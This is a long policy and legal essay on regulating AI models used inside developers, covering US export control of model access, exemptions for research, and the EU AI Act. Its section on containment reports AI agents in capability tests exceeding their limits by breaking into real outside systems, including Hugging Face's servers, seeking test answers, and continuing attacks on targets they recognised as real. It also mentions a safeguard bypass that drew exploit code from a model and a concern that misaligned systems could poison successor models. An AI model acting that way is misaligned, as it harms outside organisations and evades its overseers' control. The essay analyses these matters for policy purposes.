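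A model's permissions are the best guide to how much harm a single copy could do, but they have no common unit and describe containment more than scale. A regulator would probably need to define several levels of access and, for each, set how much computation a company could use to run the model before further duties applied.

Even this would not give the model itself a natural quantity. Going from 50 grams of a chemical to 5 tonnes takes larger reactors, more raw material and usually a lot of time, during which the company may notice problems. With a model, most of the effort goes into producing the first copy. A company that already has enough chips can then run thousands more without further development. EPA faced a similar problem with living microorganisms, which it excluded from the small-quantities exemption in its 1986 bulletin, presumably because a small amount can multiply.

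The supply of chips limits how many copies of a model a company can run, but it does not help the company track copies that leave. ECHA can require a company to trace how much of a substance it has used, lost and collected for disposal, and a discrepancy in these figures could reveal that some is missing. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a stock check would not reveal the theft. The thief could run as many copies as their own hardware allowed, and the company would have no way to collect them.

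## Export law: access by an employee can count as an export

Under US law, a company can export technology without sending it abroad. If a company in California shows controlled technical information to an engineer on a temporary visa, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export". The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes and enforces. In June 2026 Commerce used the EAR to control access to an AI model, including access by the developer's own staff.

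### What counts as an export

The EAR define "technology" as the information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item. DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, a page from a Defense Department export-control office, lists the forms it can take, including blueprints, formulae, manuals and conversations. A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

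US citizens, permanent residents and certain "protected individuals" are exempt, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. Many deemed export licences involve scientific research, so an employer can't avoid the rule just by showing that its foreign staff are researchers.

A deemed export does not always require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that nearly everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", but a company needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one. Whether one is required usually depends on the technology, who will receive it and how they will use it.

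A release must also reveal something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) explains that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough, so a file that an engineer could open but never does has not been released to that engineer. The deemed export rule also does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read.

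Export law differs greatly from drug and chemical law because it depends on the citizenship and immigration status of the person using the model. Suppose two engineers at an AI company use the same unreleased model for the same work, and one is American while the other is a Canadian on a temporary visa. Drug law would consider whether they had exposed anyone to the model, and chemical law would consider how much they used it and for what purpose. Export law treats the two engineers differently until the Canadian becomes a permanent resident.

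### Why a company's research is rarely "fundamental research"

Technology and software that result from "fundamental research" are not subject to the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

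A company can qualify as easily as a university, because the exemption depends on the freedom to publish. A sponsor may check a paper for its own confidential information, and a brief delay to protect a patent is acceptable. But once a company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, that result becomes subject to the EAR.

Most of the important work at an AI company therefore falls outside the exemption. If researchers at Anthropic publish a new method for supervising models, the method is exempt. The company's private training code is not exempt, and neither are the weights of its best model (the numbers the model learned in training) if the company keeps them secret. A single project can easily produce both exempt and non-exempt results.

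The exemption also covers only the results of research, not controlled technology that a company gives researchers for their work. If model weights required a licence, an AI company would still need one to give them to a foreign researcher who planned to publish a paper. Chemical law is less strict here, since it exempts a reagent that helps chemists study something else.

Release usually triggers duties under AI law, but a company that posts its model's weights online for anyone to download removes them from the EAR altogether. Although this exclusion does not mean the model is safe, it makes sense for a law about access, because there is little point in hiding from a foreign employee what anyone abroad can already get.

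### The 2025 rule on model weights

For a short time, the US government planned to control model weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have added the weights of certain models to the list of controlled items. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

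After the rescission, secret weights were still subject to the EAR, but without a working entry on the control list, a company generally had no reason to seek a licence before a foreign employee used them. Commerce also no longer had an obvious way to control a particular model.

### The order of June 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

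What happened next is disputed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit code.

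At 5:21pm Eastern Time on June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce. BIS can use these letters to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, without writing a public rule first. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reported that Anthropic would need a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models. The order covered every foreign national, abroad or in the United States. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes.

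Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the order included "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers and kept its other models available.

### What the order did to internal use

The order restricted only part of Anthropic's internal use. American employees and permanent residents could legally keep using both models, because giving technology to someone in the United States is an export only if the recipient is a foreign person. Anthropic did not say in either of its statements whether they did. The company trained and tested a new safeguard for Fable 5 during the shutdown, so at least some staff probably still had access.

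The legal case for the order was strongest for foreign staff who handled the weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology, though one could argue that weights are closer to object code, since a computer runs them and people cannot read them. An accountant who only types questions into the model never sees the weights, and the case for calling that use an export is as weak as it is for a customer.

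Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Over time, it could also make it very hard for American AI companies to hire foreign talent. Employers in other industries can often give foreign engineers work that doesn't involve the controlled technology. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, an engineer who couldn't use the best internal model would be at a serious disadvantage.

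The order named only two models, so it did not apply to any stronger model Anthropic might have been developing. It restricted internal use, but release prompted it. The order came three days after release, although the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before, when Anthropic's foreign employees had presumably used the model too.

### How Commerce eased and withdrew the order

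Commerce relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The quoted passage does not mention Fable 5. On a literal reading, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could again use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, which was designed for the public.

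On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

According to Spencer Fane, the final letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, but only "before broad release". It made no specific promise about when its own staff could start using a model. Commerce kept the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but did not set out criteria for doing so.

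### Is a reply from a hosted model an export?

Most people use frontier models over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers. If a model's reply counts as an export, the deemed export rule could apply to nearly every foreign employee at an AI company. If it doesn't, the rule mainly concerns the much smaller group with access to the weights or private code.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that calling a reply a release of the model is "a considerable stretch". The user gets an answer but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay relies on the 2016 rule, under which potential access is not a release. BIS also explained in that rule that the EAR do not control services as such, with two narrow exceptions. Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security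 Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if the EAR already did this.

Commerce has two possible replies. The first is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign companies of doing this. But the deemed export rule excludes object code even though an engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort, so it would be strange to treat the mere possibility of distillation more strictly.

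The other reply is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the EAR define technology by its content, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote it. The essay describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. The testers didn't try to get around the safeguards, yet in at least one category every model gave information that an expert thought the government probably controlled. The tests concerned the separate rules for military technology, and nobody built the equipment to check the answers, but the results make it plausible that a model could release controlled information.

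This second argument seems right for some replies. If a model tells a foreign engineer how to make a controlled radar component, the harm is the same as if a colleague had explained it. But a reply that corrects a spreadsheet contains no such information. Commerce's letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying any controlled information they would reveal. As Rozenshtein points out, Commerce would have to justify a blanket ban by showing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous replies.

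The argument about particular replies may matter more inside AI companies than outside them. *Just Security* notes that internal models may be more capable than public ones and lack their safeguards, so foreign employees could obtain controlled information more easily. The company could be liable in a civil case even if it did not intend the release. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, adds that foreign staff may reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools or agents that pass on their requests. An agent working for an American might save controlled information in a shared folder, and the release would happen when a foreign colleague later opened the file.

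*Just Security* recommends that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. These plans would include detailed logs of how staff use internal models, checks on who has access, security measures, training and regular audits. This would be demanding for a company with tens of thousands of agents, but some of the logs would also be useful to a regulator with concerns other than exports.

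### What the case left unsettled

Commerce withdrew the order before anyone had settled whether it was lawful. The June 12 letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked what evidence there was of such uses and whether Commerce had followed the procedure for identifying emerging technologies. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that "is informed" letters do not necessarily need the interagency review that licences go through (S&P Global, 2026).

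It is also unclear how dangerous a model must be before the government restricts it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two approaches, which are to restrict only models that give an adversary something other available models do not, or to restrict any model with a sensitive ability. Anthropic's defence relied on the first approach, and its tests of other models are good evidence that the Amazon technique added little. But Hoefer points out that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

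The two approaches would probably give similar answers for a model in internal use. A company's newest model is often more capable than any model available outside the company, so it could well qualify under the stricter test too. That would give Commerce a reason to restrict foreign employees' access before release, when there are no customers to object and the public may not know the model exists.

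Congress could end the argument over hosted replies with a narrower law that controlled deploying a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using it through a website, app or programming interface. An American company could then answer a foreign customer's prompts from a server at home without a licence, and its foreign employees could query the model in the same way. But the law would also let foreigners use the model's abilities, which was what worried the government in June.

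### What a rule about access can catch

Export law is well suited to cases where a model or the knowledge behind it reaches a foreign country. If Anthropic sent controlled weights to an office in London, that would be an export, even though the model stayed inside the company and nobody bought it. An internal deployment can therefore count as an export long before the model is released.

The EAR also apply to theft. Under the 2016 rule, someone who breaks into a database and takes controlled technology is responsible for the release, and the company is responsible only if it conspired with the thief or knew what would happen. This is fair to the victim, but it gives an AI company little extra reason to protect its weights. The rule is also written as if the thief is a person. If an agent copied its own weights to a foreign server, the transfer would look like an export, but it is much less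 clear who would be responsible.

The main gap in export law is harm that involves no foreigner. Suppose an AI company lets only American citizens with security clearances use a new model, and they let its agents change live code and run training jobs. The agents could delete customers' data or build a flaw into the next model without anyone exporting anything. Export law would not require the company to test the agents, limit their permissions or report the accident to the government.

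Restricting access to citizens could even make such an accident more likely if it excluded the foreign researchers who understood the model best. A nationality check can help keep a model from a rival state, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe to use domestically.

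## Whether the reasons for exempting research hold for models in internal use

Drug, chemical and export law each leave some research alone. Applied to a model that a company uses internally, the reasons for doing so add up to roughly this argument:

1. Research comes before use, so nobody depends on the model yet.
2. Research is contained, so its accidents stay inside the building.
3. Research is small, so even an accident that gets out does limited harm.
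4. Research is for knowledge, which is worth encouraging, and a regulator can tell it apart from commerce.
5. A check at release will catch whatever the researchers missed.

If all these premises hold, a regulator can safely wait until release, though not every premise has to hold in every case. Weak containment matters less if the experiment is tiny, and a chemist who destroys the only sample needs no later check. But if several premises fail together, calling the work "research" gives little reason to exempt it.

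### Research comes before use

This is plainly true while a company is pretraining a model, because the network can't yet do anything useful. It can also stay true long afterwards. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech-generating model, in late 2022 and made it publicly available only in early 2024. In between, the company used the prototype for safety research and to work out what safeguards it needed.

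A defender of the exemption could go further and argue that early internal use is a kind of research. Staff who try a model on their own work find faults that no test was designed to find, and it is better for staff to find them than for customers to.

But the staff then come to depend on the model. Kwon and Casper point out that AI laws inherited from product regulation the assumption that development and deployment happen at different times. An internal model can pass gradually from an experiment to something the company relies on, without anyone deploying it on a particular day. Meta's TestGen-LLM is an early example. Stix and colleagues think the paper about it was probably the first report of AI-written code in use on an industrial scale. Meta used the model only internally, but the code it wrote became part of how Meta built Instagram and Facebook.

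The premise therefore holds only for the first part of a model's life. That part was short for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours.

### Research is contained

Companies test models for dangerous abilities in isolated environments, with invented targets and usually no internet access. Until the summer of 2026, this was probably the most convincing part of the argument for exempting research. Then agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

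OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of the incident. In May and June, the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent with internet access it should not have had, but the people who led the security response in July did not understand the extent of the problem. On July 5, the company opened a security incident, made some fixes and resumed its tests. Agents were back online by July 8, and from July 11 they were running code on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company announced its involvement on July 21.

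Most of the activity came from one internal research model, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running on Sol also took part. Both models had reduced safeguards because the test was supposed to measure the most they could do. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems.

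OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. It attacked the same target in four of the six. The models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic had incorrectly told each model that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

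In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first review had missed. It involved one run of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A defender of the exemption could fairly call this a good record, and the weaknesses look fixable. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if it had isolated the test environments as intended.

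This is only partly reassuring. The companies run so many tests that even a tiny failure rate produces victims, who may not notice what happened. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, and Anthropic itself didn't find the January break-in until August. The problem also extends beyond two careless companies. According to Axios, Meta has said that its models hacked real systems during testing, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

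Agents are also harder to contain than chemicals, because an agent with a hard task may spend many hours trying to get past an obstacle (Anthropic's runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours) and can find a weakness that nobody would hit by chance. A company also can't count on the model to stop by itself. In July Anthropic mostly blamed the faulty test setup, but by September it had concluded that its models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and carried on. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of that test, the model usually continued.

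Before the incident, OpenAI was already monitoring a large majority of its employees' use of coding agents, but it was not monitoring these tests, which almost anyone would call research. The tests therefore had less protection than everyday programming, and this is the detail hardest to reconcile with exempting research.

### Research is small

Plenty of AI research is done on a small scale. A doctoral student can use one computer to learn something new about a neural network, and Anthropic's experiment with automated researchers used only nine agents.

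Research as a whole, though, uses most of AI companies' development computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and the final training runs behind its products took 10%. A single test can also be large. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that in one test roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

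The scale could become much greater. If AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading company's present computing could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

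This forecast depends on a large assumption, but it shows that calling something research does not limit its size. A law could exempt only small research, as EU chemical law partly does. The protection would then come from the size limit, which a regulator could also apply to any other internal use.

### Research is for knowledge

Governments exempt research partly because they want more of it. The line between research and commerce is also workable, since EPA has used one for decades, mainly by asking whether anyone is trying to learn something. Kwon and Casper accept that too narrow an exemption could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Some of the research affected would be safety research. The tests that went wrong in 2026 were attempts to find out how dangerous the models were, and the public is better off if companies keep running such tests.

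At an AI company, however, the product often depends mainly on knowledge. A better way to train a model is both a discovery and a commercial advantage, and the company will usually keep it secret. When employees use a model to speed up work on the next one, they are officially doing research, but Kwon and Casper note that the model is also in operation, doing work the company wants done. The company chooses whether to call this research or deployment, and it has an obvious reason to choose the label with fewer duties. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* finds that even the EU's research provisions hardly support exempting internal deployment altogether, though they allow some exemptions.

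A model's purpose is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was a research prototype being tested, while a model that matches invoices to payments has a commercial purpose and may never hurt anyone. The value of research is a good reason to keep the paperwork light, but it isn't evidence that the research is safe.

### A check at release will catch what was missed

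It makes sense to wait until release to check a model for one large class of harm, misuse by people outside the company. A model can't help a stranger commit fraud or build a weapon until the stranger has access to it, which usually means after release. By then the company has a finished version to test, and the regulator knows the model exists. A check at release is worth having whatever else the law requires.

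But the check comes too late for harm that happens during development, such as the harm at Hugging Face. It can also miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9 and discovered only on July 24 that the model had attacked real systems during a test. Anthropic admits that its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried a security exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted limits.

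Some models never reach the check. In an update to its first account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said the prototype was only for internal research, not public release. The company has since deactivated and encrypted it. Anthropic didn't plan to release its internal research model either. Stix and colleagues give another reason for companies to hold back their best models, which is that releasing them lets rivals use them. They mention Safe Superintelligence, whose only announced product is a safe superintelligence, so everything it builds before then will very likely stay inside the company.

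### How much progress fits into the wait

A late check is a bigger problem if a lot can happen before it. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a rough calculation about algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. If efficiency triples every year, developers can match today's performance a year from now with a third of the computing. If a company puts an AI system to work on its own research and efficiency then grows ninefold a year, the company would need only a ninth.

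After *t* years, efficiency will be 9^*t* times what it was at the start. A year's progress used to be a threefold gain. Since 9^0.5 = 3, the company now makes that much progress in six months.

If efficiency grows 9 times a year instead of 3, the company is moving twice as fast, because it makes what was a year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but at three times the speed, efficiency would grow 27 times a year and the same progress would take four months.

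OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. With the speed-up in the example, six months would bring as much progress as a year did at the old pace. The model a regulator examined on release day could then be well behind the ones the company was using internally.

The calculation assumes that efficiency grows smoothly, and that the boost arrives at once and never changes. In practice, the boost might come in jumps as each better model took over the research. The starting figure of 3 is reasonable but uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. They also list estimates from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the scale of the models and on which improvements count. If AI tripled those annual figures, a year's progress would take a little over three months at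 the low end and about eight months at the high end.

The most important assumption is that AI can deliver the boost at all. Sceptics reply that AI companies are short of chips to test ideas, rather than ideas themselves, and that a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips as the human ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing. In one version of their model, labour replaces computing easily, so automated researchers could speed up progress a great deal with the chips the company already has. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, extra researchers add almost nothing unless computing grows too. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, and the question is still open.

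Chan and colleagues describe three possible limits besides chips. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the people or systems planning it are. They still think a dramatic acceleration is possible. One analysis they cite suggests that, once AI does all the research, research labour would grow fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of discoveries. If that pattern lasted and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

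In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, the acceleration of AI research sustains itself only if a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities makes that research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from the gains that engineers report gives about 9% since coding agents appeared. That figure has been rising but is still too low for the acceleration to sustain itself. This doesn't refute the six-month example, which requires only a steady boost.

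The sceptics may well be right about chips, and it would be unwise to base a law on the six-month figure. But the dispute is about how much worse a speed-up could make a late check, and for Hugging Face the check would have come too late even without a speed-up.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a company uses an unreleased model as a coding agent and ships the agent's code in an app. The premises about timing, containment, size and purpose all fail, because the model is already in use, its output has reached customers, it may be writing most of the company's code, and the purpose is commercial. Checking the model at release would not fix code that customers had installed months earlier.

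The best defence of an exemption here is that engineers review the code and the company is responsible for its app, whoever wrote the code. A bug is no worse because an unreleased model wrote it. This is a good argument against special rules for the shipped code as long as engineers actually review it, but Stix and colleagues warn that agents may come to produce code faster than people can check it. The argument also doesn't cover what the agent might do while it works, such as deleting a database or reading customers' private data.

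Work by an automated researcher that trains its successor is much easier to classify as research. The system has no customers, and everything it touches may be in the company's own data centres, so it could be contained if the company took enough care. The other reasons for exempting research apply poorly, because the company relies on the system, the work may take an enormous amount of computing, and the results go straight into a commercial model.

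A check on the successor might not help much either. Chan and colleagues worry that a misaligned system, one that doesn't behave as its developers intended, could "poison" the models it helps to build. Examiners would then be looking for a flaw that nobody knew about. Flaws can also grow during training without such a system. When OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face incident, it found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that rewarded them and contributed to the model.

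A company might keep training its internal model on employees' live work, including their code and corrections. Kwon and Casper describe a system that the company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March it may be considerably more capable, particularly at navigating the company's own systems, even though no single change seemed worth reporting.

In this case research and use are the same activity, because every task both gets work done and supplies training data. The premises about timing and purpose fail completely, and a check at release would cover only the version that existed on that day. Whether the premises about size and containment hold depends on the company. A pilot with a dozen engineers, in which the model could read files but not change them, might satisfy both. The company could truthfully claim to be learning things about the model that it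 could not learn any other way, but the maker of almost any product that collects data from its users could make the same claim about its product.

If a company never releases a model, there is no check at release, but that alone doesn't mean the model needs oversight. Anthropic says it routinely tests internal prototypes, and the other reasons for exempting research may all hold for a weak prototype on an isolated machine. They will probably all fail for a model that staff rely on every day and that the company keeps to itself because it is too valuable to share. A duty that begins at release would cover neither model, so a regulator that wanted to treat them differently would have to find out how the company was using them.

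### Where the exemption still makes sense

The case for exempting research is clearest for interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a trained network. Imagine two researchers who load a small model onto a machine with no internet connection and look for the part of the network that recognises French. The model has no tools, and nobody uses its answers for anything. The work takes a few chips for a few days, and the researchers hope to publish a paper. They will never release the model, so no later check will take place, but there is no danger for a check to find. Legally requiring them to notify a regulator first would waste their time and protect nobody.

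Kwon and Casper give interpretability and work on "model organisms" as their two examples of what the EU's narrow exemption for scientific research is meant to cover. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately train to have some flaw so that they can study it.

But the same two researchers could study their company's strongest unreleased model and have agents design the experiments and run them across thousands of chips. They would still call this interpretability, but it would have much more in common with the automated researcher. Small models aren't always harmless either. Stix and colleagues make an exception for those that monitor other AI systems, since a company may trust a powerful agent only because a smaller model monitors it.

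Tests for dangerous abilities are a harder case. They are meant to produce knowledge that the public badly needs, and companies might run fewer of them if the law made them slow or legally risky. But the break-ins at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Claude attacked all came from such tests. It seems reasonable to let companies run them without asking permission if someone has checked the containment first and the companies have to report any failure. Anthropic concluded from its own review that test environments increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system in which its models run.

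## The EU AI Act: exempt research and use for the company's own purposes

Most duties under the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, begin when a product reaches the market or comes into use, much as they do under older EU laws on toys and machinery. The Act covers AI systems that a company uses for its own purposes and exempts research, but it doesn't mention internal deployment by name. Lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to the models inside AI companies. Their disagreement gained practical importance in 2026, when the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests.

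### The text

Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, so an AI company that uses its own system can be both. Every frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of tasks and developers can build it into many different products.

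The table shortens the provisions on which Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, bases his analysis of internal deployment.

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | The Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the Union market or put them into service there, and to providers that place general-purpose AI models on that market, wherever the provider is based. |
| Article 2(1)(b) | It applies to deployers of AI systems who are established or located in the Union. |
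| Article 2(1)(c) | It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems outside the Union if someone uses the system's output in the Union. |
| Article 2(6) | It exempts systems and models, with their output, that a provider specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". |
| Article 2(8) | It exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the provider markets it or puts it into service. |
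| Article 3(9) | Placing on the market means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. |
| Article 3(10) | Making available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or free. |
| Article 3(11) | Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". |
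| Article 3(63) | The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. |
| Recital 25 | Product-oriented research is exempt only until the system or model is on the market or in service. Other systems that people use for research stay covered. |
| Recital 97 | Duties for general-purpose models begin once a model is on the market. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as marketed. |

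The recitals are the introductory paragraphs in which the legislators explain a law. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

### An agent that the Act covers and a model that it may not

Suppose an AI company builds an unreleased model into a coding agent and gives the agent to its engineers in Paris. The agent is an AI system, and the company has put it into service for its own use. But Article 2(1)(a) covers a general-purpose model only once the company places it on the market, and the company has not supplied this model to any customer. On this reading, the Act covers the agent but not the model inside it.

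Applying the Act to a coding agent achieves very little if the model it runs on is outside the Act. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, explain that the demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices, critical infrastructure, hiring or policing. A coding agent is normally none of these. The duties written for frontier models apply to the model itself. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the provider of a model with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

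Recital 97 treats the model in the Paris agent as placed on the market, which seems to close the gap. But it exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts old meeting notes probably qualifies, but one that writes most of the code in a commercial product or helps decide which employees to dismiss probably doesn't.

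The recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that the exception for internal processes never covers a frontier model. But "always" could also mean only after the model reaches the market, because the recital then excludes models used before that point solely for research, development and prototyping.

### Arguments for covering internal use

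Pistillo offers four arguments that the Act covers internal deployment. The most direct is that a company puts a system into service when it makes the system available to its own staff in the Union. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use it to mean making something available, and the Act's definition of an AI system does not depend on whether the user is an employee or a customer. Wernick and Meding independently conclude that "putting into service" includes in-house use, citing the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules. The words "own use" would be hard to explain if it did not include in-house use.

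Pistillo also argues that internal use can amount to placing a system on the market. The Act requires a commercial activity but not a sale, and the Blue Guide describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's deforestation regulation even counts use in the trader's own business. This reading would solve the puzzle about models, since a company that used a model in its business would have placed it on the market. But it stretches ordinary language, and Pistillo admits that it would remove nearly all the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) describe the Act's requirements as covering products and services that a developer sells, licenses or passes to external users, which is how most people would understand "market".

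The other two arguments depend on where people are. If an engineer in the Union uses an internal agent at work, the company is a deployer there, even if it developed the agent elsewhere. If the agent runs in the United States but staff in the Union use its output, Article 2(1)(c) applies. Both arguments hold even if no one has marketed the system. But both provisions refer only to AI systems, so they do not by themselves trigger the duties for general-purpose models.

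The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models include a model used for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. Pistillo cites this in support of his broad reading of the market. Since Recital 97 exempts some internal processes, the example presumably concerns those that are essential to a product or affect people's rights. Even so, it shows that the Commission thinks a company can place a model on the market without giving it to anyone. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they are a good indication of how the AI Office will read the Act.

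### Arguments against

The best argument that the Act does not cover models used only inside a company is that it treats systems and models differently. It applies to systems when a company places them on the market or puts them into service, but to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The legislators could have added "putting into service" for models but did not. Article 3(63) strengthens the argument by excluding models in research or prototyping from the definition of a general-purpose model.

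Pistillo replies that AI companies rarely use a model on its own. They build it into a system to make it useful, and Recital 97 then treats the model as placed on the market. He adds that the alternative would be perverse, because the Act would cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones. He acknowledges that legislators may have wanted lighter rules for general-purpose models than for systems, which could explain such a result.

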